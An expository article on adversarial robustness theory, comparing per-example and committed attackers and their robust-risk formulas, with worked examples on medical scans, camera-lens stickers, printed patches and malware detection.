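# Two Definitions of Adversarial Robustness: Attackers Who Choose for Each Input and Attackers Who Commit in Advance

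## What robust risk is and the two ways to define it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, introduces them with two cases: faint noise on a picture, which a person does not notice but which changes the label an image classifier assigns, and small stickers on a traffic sign that mislead a self-driving car. Robust risk is, roughly, the model's error rate when the attacker does the worst that the rules allow.

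Robust risk has two formulas, one for an attacker who looks at each picture before choosing the noise and one for an attacker who must choose a single pattern of noise and add it to every picture. The first attacker can usually do more harm. The same model can score well on one formula and badly on the other.

### From ordinary risk to robust risk

A classifier h is a function that takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a label. The data distribution D describes how inputs and their true labels turn up together in the world, as pairs (x, y), some of them often and some rarely. A loss function puts a price on each answer. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is just the error rate. The ordinary risk of h is

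R(h) = E[ loss(h(x), y) ]

This expression is the classifier's average loss over pairs (x, y) drawn from D. The E denotes this average, called the expectation.

An attacker now tampers with inputs at test time, after training is over and the classifier is fixed. Under both definitions of robust risk, the training data are clean. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, distinguish this setting from learning from a training set that an adversary has corrupted. The literature on corrupted training sets covers malicious noise and "poisoning" (planting harmful examples among the training data). Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, lists it as a complementary line of work.

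To define the first kind of robust risk one has to say what the attacker may do to each input. The perturbation set U(x) holds every input that the attacker may put in the place of x. For images, a standard choice lets each pixel value move by at most some small amount ρ, as Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, describe it. The per-example risk is then

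R_point(h) = E[ sup over z in U(x) of loss(h(z), y) ]

This risk is the worst loss that any allowed replacement can cause for each example, averaged over all examples. "Sup" is short for supremum, the largest value, or the least upper bound where no largest value exists. Under the 0-1 loss, an example counts as an error if even one z in U(x) gets the wrong label.

The other attacker works with a transformation family 𝒯, a set of maps T, each of which turns every possible input into an altered input. This attacker picks one map and lives with it. The committed risk is

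R_com(h) = sup over T in 𝒯 of E[ loss(h(T(x)), y) ]

This risk is the highest average loss that any single transformation produces when it is applied to all the examples.

The two definitions differ mainly in the order of the supremum and the expectation. In R_point the supremum is inside the expectation, so the attacker chooses after seeing x. In R_com it is outside, so the attacker chooses before the test input x is drawn. A committed attacker may still know the distribution D and every detail of the classifier h, which appears under the supremum in both formulas. As long as every T(x) lies in U(x), R_com never exceeds R_point.

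Moving the supremum also affects whether the risk is well defined. Each average inside R_com is an ordinary risk, the error rate of h on data that T has altered, and it is well defined when h and T are reasonably well behaved. But *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) shows that for some classifiers, the set of inputs open to attack is so irregular that the usual (Borel) theory of probability does not define its probability, which leaves R_point undefined. The paper fixes this in Euclidean space by using a larger collection of sets, the Lebesgue-measurable ones. People measuring real networks can ignore this problem, but it has led to faulty proofs.

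### Three scans and two transformations

Suppose a classifier checks medical scans for a bright spot, and two numbers describe each scan: the brightness of the spot and the brightness of the tissue around it. A scan is actually abnormal when the spot is at least 20 units brighter than the surrounding tissue. The classifier ignores the surrounding tissue and answers "abnormal" whenever the spot's brightness is 50 or more. The attacker can darken or brighten a whole scan by 10 units, so 𝒯 has two members and U(x) consists of the two altered versions of x. The distribution gives each of three scans a probability of one third.

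| Scan (spot, surroundings; true label) | Loss, unaltered | Loss, darkened | Loss, brightened | Worse of the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (55, 30; abnormal) | 0 | 1 (spot at 45) | 0 (spot at 65) | 1 |
| B (45, 40; normal) | 0 | 0 (spot at 35) | 1 (spot at 55) | 1 |
| C (42, 38; normal) | 0 | 0 (spot at 32) | 1 (spot at 52) | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The ordinary risk is 0. A committed attacker compares the averages under "darkened" and "brightened" and brightens every scan, for a committed risk of 2/3. An attacker who sees each scan chooses separately for each one, darkening A and brightening B and C, for a per-example risk of 1. The same classifier can therefore be accurately described as never wrong, wrong two-thirds of the time, or always wrong, depending on which risk is reported.

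### Where the two definitions come from

Researchers have studied robustness at test time for more than two decades, according to Hanneke and Shaeiri, but the subject drew wide attention only after 2013, when it became clear how easily small changes could fool deep image networks. The per-example formula owes much of its current prominence to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They proposed training a network by finding the parameters that minimise the average, over examples, of the maximum loss an attacker can cause within the allowed set. This is a min-max problem in which the inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice, each step of this adversarial training searches for a version of each training image that causes high loss, then updates the network on those versions. Mądry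 and colleagues traced such worst-case formulations back to the statistician Abraham Wald and did not claim the idea as new.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro brought the same risk into learning theory in 2019. Most applied work used a ball of small pixel changes as U(x), but they allowed any nonempty set. Their theorems therefore apply to a limit on pixel changes and also to, say, a list of permitted word swaps in a text.

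The committed attacker was introduced separately, in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which showed that adding a single small vector v to nearly any natural image could change the label that a network predicts. For VGG-F, an image network of the time, one such vector changed the prediction on 93.7% of a validation set of 50,000 images, while changing no pixel value by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Such a vector is called a universal perturbation, and in the notation above it is the transformation T(x) = x + v.

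R_com can't be read directly off results like this one, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted changed predictions, not errors against the true label. The share of changed predictions is called the fooling ratio, and *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the most widely adopted measure of a universal perturbation. It can differ from the error rate under attack because a prediction that was already wrong can change to the right one, or stay wrong without adding to the count. If a classifier has an ordinary error rate e and a perturbation has a fooling ratio f, the error rate under attack can lie anywhere from f − e to f + e (within the limits of 0 and 1). The difference is negligible for a very accurate classifier, but with e at 25% and f at 90%, the error rate under attack could be as low as 65%.

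*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) defines the ordinary, per-example and universal risks, all with losses against the true label, and points out that the last two are not equivalent. In the per-example risk the perturbation depends on the particular x, whereas a universal perturbation has to work across the whole distribution.

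Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) study the general version, with an arbitrary family 𝒯, in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*. Their main aim was to find predictors that keep working when the data in use differ from the training data, and they describe that difference as a transformation of the inputs. Attacks are one of several applications. There, they write, the framework restricts the attacker to "commit" without knowledge of the test samples, and they concede that it is less general than the per-example model. Because the transformation need not come from an attacker, R_com has a meaning even when there isn't one. For example, if a hospital buys a new scanner that produces images 10 units brighter, the classifier in the table is in exactly the situation shown in the "brightened" column.

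### The true label must survive the change

Both formulas compare the classifier's prediction on the altered input with y, the label of the original input. This makes sense only if the allowed changes do not change the true label. Montasser, Shao and Abbe state outright that labels do not change under the transformations in 𝒯. In the per-example model, this assumption is usually implicit in the choice of U(x).

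The scans satisfy it exactly, because darkening or brightening a whole scan shifts the spot and its surroundings equally, so the difference in scan A stays at 25 units. If the attacker could darken the spot alone, reducing that difference to 15 units, scan A would become normal by the true rule. A classifier that answered "normal" would then be right about the altered scan, but both formulas would still count its answer as an error. The same happens with handwritten digits if 𝒯 contains a half turn, which changes a 6 into a 9.

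Some definitions avoid the assumption by comparing the answer with the true label of the altered input. This version is called "exact-in-the-ball" risk, and the version that keeps the original label is called "constant-in-the-ball" or "corrupted-instance" risk. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) observes that an optimal classifier can have zero exact-in-the-ball risk, while the best classifier under the original-label version may still have a positive risk. For two classes and an attacker who can move each input by a distance of at most ε, Pydi and Jog show that zero risk with original labels is possible only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart. A high robust risk can therefore mean that U(x) is too large for the task rather than that the model is poor. If U(x) or 𝒯 allows changes that alter the true label, the set of allowed changes has to be corrected,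 because improving h cannot fix the problem.

### The vocabulary of learning theory

So far we have taken the classifier h as given. Learning theory studies how good a classifier one can obtain from a limited number of labelled examples drawn from D. The result is compared with a hypothesis class H, a set of predictors fixed in advance. For the scans, H might contain the cut-off rule "abnormal if the spot's brightness is at least t" for every number t.

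OPT∞ is the smallest committed risk that any predictor in H achieves. For the cut-off rules and the three scans, it is 1/3. The rule with t = 60 errs only on scan A when the attacker darkens it. No rule does better, because a cut-off low enough to label the darkened A (spot at 45) abnormal also labels the brightened B (spot at 55) abnormal, although B is normal. The theory of committed attackers also often uses the composed class H∘𝒯, which contains every function formed by applying a transformation in 𝒯 and then a predictor in H. In this example it is no larger than H, because brightening by 10 and then cutting at 50 is the same as cutting at 40.

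The VC dimension d, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. A cut-off rule can give a single spot value either label. But no cut-off labels the lower of two different values abnormal and the higher one normal, so this class has d = 1.

The dual VC dimension d* swaps the roles of points and predictors. It is the size of the largest set of predictors for which the available inputs produce every possible pattern of answers. For cut-off rules it is again 1, since no scan is abnormal by the rule t = 50 and normal by the rule t = 40. But d and d* can differ. Suppose a class has three predictors and eight inputs, one for each pattern of answers the predictors can give. Then d* = 3, but d is only 1, because labelling two points in all four ways would take at least four predictors.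 This is the largest d* possible when d = 1, by the general bound d* ≤ 2^(d+1) − 1, which Montasser (2026) cites and some classes attain. At d = 10 the bound allows a d* of 2,047. Many natural classes have a d* far below the bound, and for halfspaces (rules that divide space with a flat boundary) d* equals d.

Sample complexity is the smallest number m of labelled examples with which some learner can, for every distribution, come within ε of the best risk in H with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, if H is the set of cut-off rules, there is no attacker, and the true rule is itself a cut-off, a learner can set t to the lowest spot value it has seen labelled "abnormal". Its error rate exceeds 5% only if all m examples missed a region just above the true cut-off that holds 5% of the probability, and the chance of that is at most 0.95^m. With 59 examples this chance is below 5%, so 59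 examples suffice for ε = δ = 0.05.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the predictor in H with the fewest errors on the training sample. Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) picks the one with the fewest errors when an attacker may replace each training input x by the worst member of U(x). On the three scans, ERM can pick any cut-off above 45 and up to 55, since all of these make no errors. RERM picks a cut-off above 55, where only scan A counts as an error under attack, but this cut-off also misclassifies scan A without an attack. Hanneke and Shaeiri treat RERM as the formal version of adversarial training. Montasser calls the practical methods heuristics for RERM, which seems more accurate because a search for the worst z in a deep network is not guaranteed to find it.

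A learning problem is realizable if some predictor in H has zero robust risk. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner only has to do nearly as well as the best predictor in H. With cut-off rules, the scan problem is realizable without an attacker, because t = 50 makes no errors, but it is not realizable under either robust risk. If H instead contains the rules "abnormal if the spot exceeds its surroundings by at least c", the problem is realizable with or without an attacker, because c = 20 makes no errors on any version of any scan. Realizability under attack is therefore a stronger assumption than ordinary realizability, and it depends on the allowed changes as well as the data.

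Finally, a learner can be proper, meaning it must output a member of H, or improper, meaning it may output something else, most often a majority vote over several members. A majority vote over three cut-off rules is just the middle cut-off, so voting adds nothing there. But a vote over three straight-line boundaries in a plane generally produces a boundary with corners, which no single line can match. ERM and RERM are both proper. This is not a serious limitation for ordinary risk, since ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension.

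## Deciding what the attacker knows and when it chooses

People usually describe a threat in words, such as "someone could put a sticker on the camera". To turn that description into a formula, we have to decide what the attacker knows when it chooses and how often it can choose. *SoK* (2024), a survey of what attackers know about the classifiers they attack, treats the order in which the attacker and defender move, and whether they play more than once, as key to understanding the problem in practice. Five questions cover most cases.

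### Five questions about the attacker

R_point and R_com both assume that the attacker sees the trained model. Mummadi and colleagues make this explicit for universal perturbations. Their attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, can run any input through it, and has data from the same distribution as the future inputs, but does not know those inputs. An attacker with less access can do no more harm, so both formulas remain valid upper bounds. At the other extreme, the "NoBox" attacker of *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) cannot even query the target and has to practise on similar stand-in classifiers. The bounds may be loose for such an attacker, but any lower figure holds only while the model stays secret.

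*Does the attacker see the individual input before choosing the change?* If not, R_com is the natural starting point. But a map T can depend on x. Software that computes fresh noise for every picture is a single map, and the attacker may have written it months in advance. If 𝒯 contains every map that keeps T(x) inside U(x), an attacker who commits to one of them loses only knowledge of the label. R_com otherwise describes a weaker attacker only when 𝒯 is limited to maps that cannot tailor the change freely to each input, such as those that add one fixed vector.

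*Does the attacker know the true label?* In R_point, the replacement z may depend on y as well as x. If the attacker sees x but has to guess y, the risk is lower, and the size of the gap depends on how ambiguous the labels are. If x determines y, the risk is the same.

A defender can keep several classifiers and pick one at random for each input. The risk then depends on whether the attacker sees the pick before moving the input. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a line. Half of the probability lies at 0, where the label is negative, and the rest is split evenly between −1 and 1, where it is positive. The attacker can move any point by at most 1. One classifier labels points positive only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Each has an ordinary risk of 1/4 and a per-example risk of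 1. Choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the per-example risk to 3/4, because an attacker who moves the point at 0 has to guess which side will fool the classifier and is wrong half the time. If the attacker sees the coin before moving, the risk returns to 1.

*Can it act anew for each input, and try again after a failure?* R_point requires an attacker who can see each input and respond to it. Retries matter when the predictor is random. In the example, each new attempt on the point at 0 succeeds with probability 1/2, so the risk after k attempts is 1 − (1/2)^(k+1), which is 3/4 for one attempt and over 98% for five. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that randomness can directly increase a defence's vulnerability to repeated attacks, and recommends avoiding it where possible. A defender can instead tie the random draw to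 the input, so that the same input always gets the same answer. *ADS-C* (2026) does this in a defence against people who copy a model from its answers. This makes exact repeats useless, but an attacker who wants a wrong answer can submit a slightly different input and get a new draw.

The table gives the formula for each set of answers. E_h is the average over the predictor's random draws.

| Sees the model | Sees the input | Knows the label | Sees the random draw | Chooses anew for each input | Risk |
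|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | none to see | yes | R_point = E[ sup over z in U(x) of loss(h(z), y) ] |
| yes | yes | no | none to see | yes | E[ sup over z in U(x) of E[ loss(h(z), y) given x ] ] |
| knows the odds | yes | yes | no | yes, one attempt | E[ sup over z in U(x) of E_h[ loss(h(z), y) ] ] |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes, one attempt | E_h[ R_point(h) ] |
| yes | no | no | none to see | no | R_com = sup over T in 𝒯 of E[ loss(h(T(x)), y) ] |
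| yes | when setting the strength | when setting the strength | none to see | strength only | sup over directions v of E[ sup over τ from −ε to ε of loss(h(x + τv), y) ] |
| no, the defender trains afterwards | no | no | none to see | no | sup over T in 𝒯 of inf over h in H of E[ loss(h(T(x)), y) ] |

### What the committed attacker commits to

The attacker in R_com commits after the defender has trained h but before the test inputs arrive. The best a defender can do against this attacker is OPT∞, the infimum over h of the supremum over T.

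The last row of the table reverses that order. The attacker chooses T before training, and the defender learns of the choice and fits h to it. In the three-scan example, a cut-off of 40 makes no errors if the attacker announces that it will darken every scan, and a cut-off of 60 makes none if it announces that it will brighten them. The value of this game is therefore 0, whereas OPT∞ is 1/3. A hospital that knows its new scanner's settings before retraining benefits from this order. But an attacker can study a company's public model before choosing T, so the company can't use a low value for the reversed order to judge its own risk.

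The defender gets this advantage only if it learns what the attacker chose. If the attacker fixes T early but keeps it secret, the defender must prepare for every T in the family, and the guarantee a single fixed predictor can offer is still OPT∞.

### When the order of moves stops mattering

A player never does worse by moving second, so the supremum of the infimum is at most the infimum of the supremum. The two are equal when the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Minimax theorems give conditions for equality, and the usual way to meet them is to let both sides randomise.

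Suppose the hospital uses a cut-off of 40 with probability 1/3 and 60 with probability 2/3, with a new draw for each scan. Darkening then causes an expected error of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and brightening causes 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. If the attacker darkens with probability 2/3 and brightens with probability 1/3, no cut-off has an expected error below 2/9. Neither side gains from knowing the other's odds, so it makes no difference who announces them first. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) uses the general fact that every game with finitely many options has an equilibrium in randomised strategies, as this one does.

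The draw must stay secret. An attacker who sees which cut-off is in force brightens against 40 and darkens against 60, for a risk of 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, which is worse than the 1/3 that a fixed cut-off of 60 guarantees. A defender who randomises once during training and then ships the result has, in effect, shown the attacker the draw.

Meunier and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for the per-example attacker. The attacker may scatter each point at random within a distance ε, and the defender may mix classifiers. For a bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, the lowest risk that the defender can guarantee by moving first equals the highest risk that the attacker can guarantee by moving first. An attacker who has never seen the classifiers can therefore do as much harm to an optimal mixture as one who knows the mixture. Scattering gains nothing against a fixed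 classifier and helps only an attacker who has to move first. In the example on the line, both orders give a risk of 3/4 when the defender is limited to those two classifiers, though a classifier that always answers "negative" would have a risk of 1/2.

Where this theorem applies, it doesn't matter whether the attacker sees the mixture of classifiers. The theorem does not make R_point equal to R_com, because the attacker sees every input in both versions of the game.

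Meunier and colleagues note that randomising is unnecessary when the classes are far enough apart, because some deterministic classifier is already optimal. An earlier paper, *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), had found an advantage for randomised classifiers against attackers who are penalised for their changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, mixtures of networks beat a single adversarially trained network by only a little over 1 percentage point under attack, and training two networks took about four times as long as training one. Meunier and colleagues thought the experiments too computationally demanding to support precise conclusions. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), which studies people who game automated decisions, warns that existing regulations may limit the use of randomised classifiers.

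### A fixed direction with a free strength

A universal perturbation works badly when the attacker has to choose it first, for the same reason that an announced brightening does. Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, consider any class of classifiers that is closed under input shifts, meaning that if f(x) is in the class, so is f(x + b) for every vector b. Multi-layer networks generally satisfy this, since the constants in the first layer can absorb b. A defender who knows the perturbation v can then subtract it, so the best achievable loss is the same for every v, including zero. Choi and Farnia conclude that the game has no equilibrium in which the attacker plays one fixed, non-zero perturbation. Their proof does not rule out a trivial exception, where the defender's strategy is so robust that no allowed perturbation changes the loss.

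They then let the attacker choose a strength τ, positive or negative, for each input, while still committing to one direction v for all inputs. They call v a universal adversarial direction. This attacker lies between the committed and the per-example attacker, and its risk has a supremum over v outside the expectation and a supremum over τ inside it. Subtracting the change no longer works, because its size and sign vary from input to input.

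To analyse this game, Choi and Farnia approximate the loss. For each training example, they take the gradient, a vector describing how the loss responds to small changes in the input. The gain from moving along v grows roughly with the square of the gradient's component along v. The best direction is therefore the one for which this square has the largest average over the examples, which is the top principal component of the matrix whose rows are these gradients.

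The approximate game has an equilibrium in which the attacker uses a single fixed direction if two conditions hold. The top principal component must be unique for every classifier that is optimal in the approximate game, and a set of matrices built from the losses and gradients of all classifiers in the class must be convex and compact. In the proof, the attacker can first use a weighted blend of directions, so a standard minimax theorem applies. The blend reduces to one direction when the top component is unique. If up to r components tie, the attacker may have to randomise within an r-dimensional space.

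In their experiments the top component was always unique. The convexity condition is harder to believe for deep networks, and the equilibrium belongs to the approximate game in any case. The theorem is therefore better at explaining why a direction can still work after a defender responds than at predicting what will happen to a particular network. The experiments also show that the standard gradient-based search for v can badly understate R_com. On CIFAR-10, a universal perturbation found this way reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network from 92.4% to 44.7%, and a universal direction reduced it to 11.3%. The direction still reduced accuracy to 15.5% when its strength was the same for every image, which makes it a committed attack. Most of the extra damage to this network therefore came from a better search for v.

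### A sticker on a camera lens

*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) divides sticker attacks into those on the lens and those on the object. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film and placed the film over a lens, where each dot appears as a faint blur in every frame. The attacker knows the model but not the future frames, and cannot rearrange the dots between frames, so the committed risk R_com fits. The change is not quite a universal perturbation, because a dot blends its colour into each pixel and hardly changes a pixel that already has that colour. R_com still covers this case, with 𝒯 as the set of printable dot patterns.

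The average needs more care. Li and colleagues optimised each sticker for images of one class c, which corresponds to

sup over T in 𝒯 of E[ loss(h(T(x)), y) given y = c ]

On the ImageNet test set, a six-dot pattern reduced a ResNet-50 network's accuracy on street signs from 64% to 32%. If street signs made up 2% of what a camera sees and accuracy on everything else stayed the same, the overall error rate would rise by only 0.64 percentage points, so the ordinary R_com would reflect little of what matters about this attack. In five videos of 1,000 frames each, filmed through real stickers, the network was right in 27% of frames on average and gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 52%. Li and colleagues report no such figures for the same videos without a sticker, but changes of viewpoint alone would hardly produce the chosen answer so often.

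The per-example risk would overstate this threat by allowing a new pattern for every frame, and a family 𝒯 that is too broad would overstate it too. When Li and colleagues dropped the requirement that the dots be printable and inconspicuous, a digital pattern caused 83% of street signs to be classified as "projector", while the realistic six-dot patterns reached their targets 33% of the time on average. *AdvRain* (2023), which imitates raindrops on the lens, is limited in the same way because the optics allow only blurry spots.

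In deployment, a defender who wrongly chose R_point would see lower accuracy on clean images, in exchange for protection against attacks that are impossible with a sticker. A defender who relied on the overall average would see one camera misread one kind of object until somebody cleaned the lens, while the error rate across all cameras barely changed. If errors continue after cleaning and follow no fixed pattern, the attacker may be altering frames in software, in which case R_point is the right risk.

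### A printed patch in the scene

Montasser and colleagues list adversarial patches among the attacks that people construct before seeing test examples. The printed pattern v is indeed fixed, but its position, size and angle in the image, together called a, are not. Write P(x, v, a) for the image x with the patch in it. If passers-by and camera angles determine a, it is simply part of the random input, and the risk is a committed one:

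sup over v of E[ loss(h(P(x, v, a)), y) ]

If the attacker looks at each scene and decides where to put the patch, a second supremum appears inside:

sup over v of E[ sup over a of loss(h(P(x, v, a)), y) ]

This has the same form as the risk for universal directions. *Adversarial Sticker* (2021) is closer to the per-example definition. Its attacker uses existing, ordinary stickers and chooses only how to paste them, so there is nothing to optimise in advance. The risk is then R_point, where U(x) is the set of possible placements.

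The usual per-example test, in which every pixel may change by a small amount ρ, overstates the threat from a printed patch by letting the attacker redesign the change for each image. It also doesn't cover patches, which change a few pixels by far more than ρ, so a model can pass the test and still fail when shown one. If the defender assumed random placement but the attacker chooses the position, errors on scenes with the patch will exceed the tested rate and cluster at particular positions.

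### A malware author who edits each file

A malware author who edits files to get them past a detector sees each input, knows its label and can make a different edit for every file. Even without the detector's weights, the author can often scan a draft, change it and scan it again. This is the per-example attacker. U(x) contains the edited versions of a malicious file that still do the same harm. For a harmless file it contains only the file itself, because nobody is disguising it. With π as the share of malicious files, the risk is

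R_point = π × (share of malware with at least one version that passes) + (1 − π) × (false-alarm rate)

R_com can be much lower than this. Suppose each of three edits gets a different third of the malware past the detector. A committed attacker, who has to apply one edit to every file, evades detection with a third of the files, while an attacker who picks the right edit for each file evades detection with all of them.

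Randomising the detector gives limited protection, because the attacker can submit the same file repeatedly. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) simulated an attacker who repeats each probe and discards samples that get inconsistent answers. This increased the attacker's success against a randomised detector by 16.7%. Repeated probing can also expose the attacker, since, as *Fraternal Twins* (2017) points out, a defender who runs the model as an online service can monitor queries for patterns typical of evasion. A defender whose product runs on the attacker's own computer never sees those queries.

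If the defender had relied on R_com, the missed files in deployment would have no edit in common, and blocking any one edit would catch only some of them. Relying on R_point can be a mistake too, because it overstates the danger when many authors pass their files through the same disguising tool and change nothing else. The missed files will then carry the tool's traces, and the defender can obtain the tool and train against it as a fixed T, which is the favourable order of moves.

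## Calculating the gap between the two risks

In the malware example with three edits, the per-example attacker evaded detection three times as often as the committed one, which is the largest ratio possible with three transformations. More transformations allow a larger ratio, and with infinitely many, the committed risk can be 0% while the per-example risk is 100%. But the two risks are equal if the committed attacker has enough maps to choose from.

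### Bounds in both directions

Suppose that every T in 𝒯 keeps T(x) inside U(x). For any T and any example, the loss at T(x) is then at most the largest loss that U(x) offers:

loss(h(T(x)), y) ≤ sup over z in U(x) of loss(h(z), y)

Averaging both sides over D gives E[loss(h(T(x)), y)] ≤ R_point(h). The right-hand side does not depend on T, so taking the supremum over T gives R_com(h) ≤ R_point(h).

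Mummadi and colleagues prove this for universal perturbations by contradiction, starting from a perturbation with the highest average loss. Such a perturbation may not exist, but the direct proof does not need one. They also show that the ordinary risk is at most R_com if the attacker may leave the inputs unchanged. Without that option, the attacker may have to lower the risk. For example, a cut-off of 60 misses scan A but classifies the other two scans correctly, so the ordinary risk is 1/3. If the only available transformation brightens every scan by 10 units, the same cut-off classifies all three correctly and R_com is 0.

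For a bound in the other direction, let 𝒯 contain k transformations and let U(x) consist of T_1(x), …, T_k(x). The largest of k non-negative numbers is at most their sum, so

R_point(h) = E[ max over i of loss(h(T_i(x)), y) ] ≤ Σ_i E[ loss(h(T_i(x)), y) ] ≤ k · R_com(h)

Under the 0-1 loss, this is the union bound. The probability that at least one of k events occurs is at most the sum of their individual probabilities.

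The factor k cannot be improved. Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs, each with a clean version that the classifier gets right and a damaged version that it gets wrong. Transformation T_i damages input i and leaves the other 99 unchanged. Every transformation has an error rate of 1%, so R_com is 1%. But every input has a transformation that damages it, so R_point is 100%.

The sum in the middle of the bound is often more informative than k · R_com. For the three scans, the sum is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, which equals R_point because no scan fails under both changes, whereas k · R_com is 4/3, which is uninformative because a risk cannot exceed 1. Overlap between the failures makes R_point smaller than the sum. If 100 transformations each caused failures on 1% of the inputs, R_point would be 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, if the failures were independent, and 1% if they all fell on the same inputs. With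 an R_com of 1% for 100 transformations, R_point can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%. An evaluator who has kept the result for each example under each transformation can find R_point by counting the examples that failed at least once.

The same reasoning applies to an attacker who commits only to a type of attack. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, consider several perturbation types, such as faint noise on every pixel, larger changes concentrated on a few pixels, and small rotations. They compare the average of the per-example risks for the separate types with the risk against an attacker who picks the worst type for each input, and they regard the latter as the more natural measure for security. An attacker who picks one type for all inputs, but adapts the change within that type, falls in between. For n types,

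average over types ≤ worst single type ≤ worst type for each input ≤ n × average over types

Tramèr and Boneh give examples where the average is informative and where it misleads. With two balanced classes, a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error rate of 50% under every type of perturbation. Its error rate is also 50% against an attacker who picks the type for each input, since the same half of the inputs fail each time. Another classifier relies on a single feature that faint noise cannot flip but a concentrated change can. If that feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, the classifier's error rate is 5% under faint noise and 100% under concentrated changes. The average of 52.5% is close to the first classifier's 50%, but even an attacker who commits in advance to concentrated changes makes the second classifier fail on every input.

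### Families with infinitely many transformations

If 𝒯 is countably infinite, its members can be numbered T_1, T_2 and so on, and the bound by the sum still holds. The fixed factor k no longer exists, but if R_com is 0, R_point is also 0, because every term in the sum is 0.

Uncountable families can lack even this property. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], and let the classifier be right about every x in that interval but wrong once x is moved to x + 2. For each t in [0, 1], the transformation T_t moves t to t + 2 and leaves every other point where it is. Since x equals t with probability 0, every T_t has an error rate of 0, and R_com = 0. But U(x) contains x + 2 for every x, so R_point = 1.

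The two risks differ in the example because probability theory ignores sets of probability zero, but an attacker who sees x can use a different such set for each input. In *Minimization Interchange Theorem on Posets*, Chancelier, De Lara and Tran (2021) study when a minimum can be swapped with an integral. Reversing the signs turns this into a question about maxima. Their theorem uses an essential infimum, which ignores what happens on sets of probability zero. In the example, each T_t causes a loss of 0 except at one point, so the essential supremum of these losses is 0. Its expectation equals R_com, as the theorem requires. R_point uses the ordinary supremum, which is 1 at every x.

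This family cannot occur exactly with digital images, because there are only finitely many of them. It is the limit of the example with 100 inputs as the number of inputs grows, since N inputs and N transformations give an R_com of 1/N. If a family has a separate transformation for almost every input, we can infer almost nothing about the per-example risk from a committed risk near zero.

### When the two risks are equal

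Chancelier and colleagues, extending a theorem by Giner, give a necessary and sufficient condition for the exchange. It concerns attackers who have a finite list of transformations from 𝒯 and can pick a different one for each example. If no such attacker can achieve a risk above R_com, whatever the list, then R_com equals the expected essential supremum. Otherwise, R_com is smaller. The three scans fail the condition, because an attacker who picks between "darken" and "brighten" for each scan achieves a risk of 1, while R_com is 2/3.

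A family meets the condition if it allows splicing: for any two transformations in 𝒯 and any set of examples, 𝒯 also contains the map that applies the first transformation on that set and the second everywhere else. For the scans, adding the single spliced map "darken if the spot's brightness is 50 or more, otherwise brighten" makes all three scans fail and raises R_com to 1. A theorem by Rockafellar and Wets relies on a similar property.

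If 𝒯 contains every measurable way of choosing a replacement from U(x), it automatically allows splicing. ("Measurable" means regular enough for the probabilities to exist.) *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives two technical conditions under which an expected supremum equals the supremum of the expectation over all measurable maps. For attacks, one condition ensures that the set of examples with a harmful replacement has a well-defined probability, and the other ensures that a single measurable map can pick a harmful replacement for each of them. Both hold in every complete, separable metric space, including the Euclidean spaces in which images are vectors of pixel values. *Interchange Rules for Integral Functions* (2023) derives more general rules for exchanging the supremum and the expectation.

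In these theorems the map acts on everything that is random. For a classifier this is the pair (x, y), so the map may depend on the label as well as the input. Pydi and Jog make the dependence explicit by giving the attacker one map f_y for each label y:

sup over the maps f_y of E[ loss(h(f_y(x)), y) ], where f_y(x) lies within distance ε of x

For two classes and the 0-1 loss, they prove that the risk against an attacker who commits in advance equals R_point whenever the region that the classifier labels positive is a Borel set, which covers any region likely to arise in practice. They also show that some pair of maps attains the worst case. Each class's map moves a point into the region where the classifier gets that class wrong if the point lies within ε of that region, and leaves all other points alone. For other losses, their theorem ensures that a worst-case map exists by assuming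 upper semi-continuity, roughly that the loss never drops suddenly at a single point. The two risks are also equal under weaker conditions, because equality requires only maps that come arbitrarily close to the worst case.

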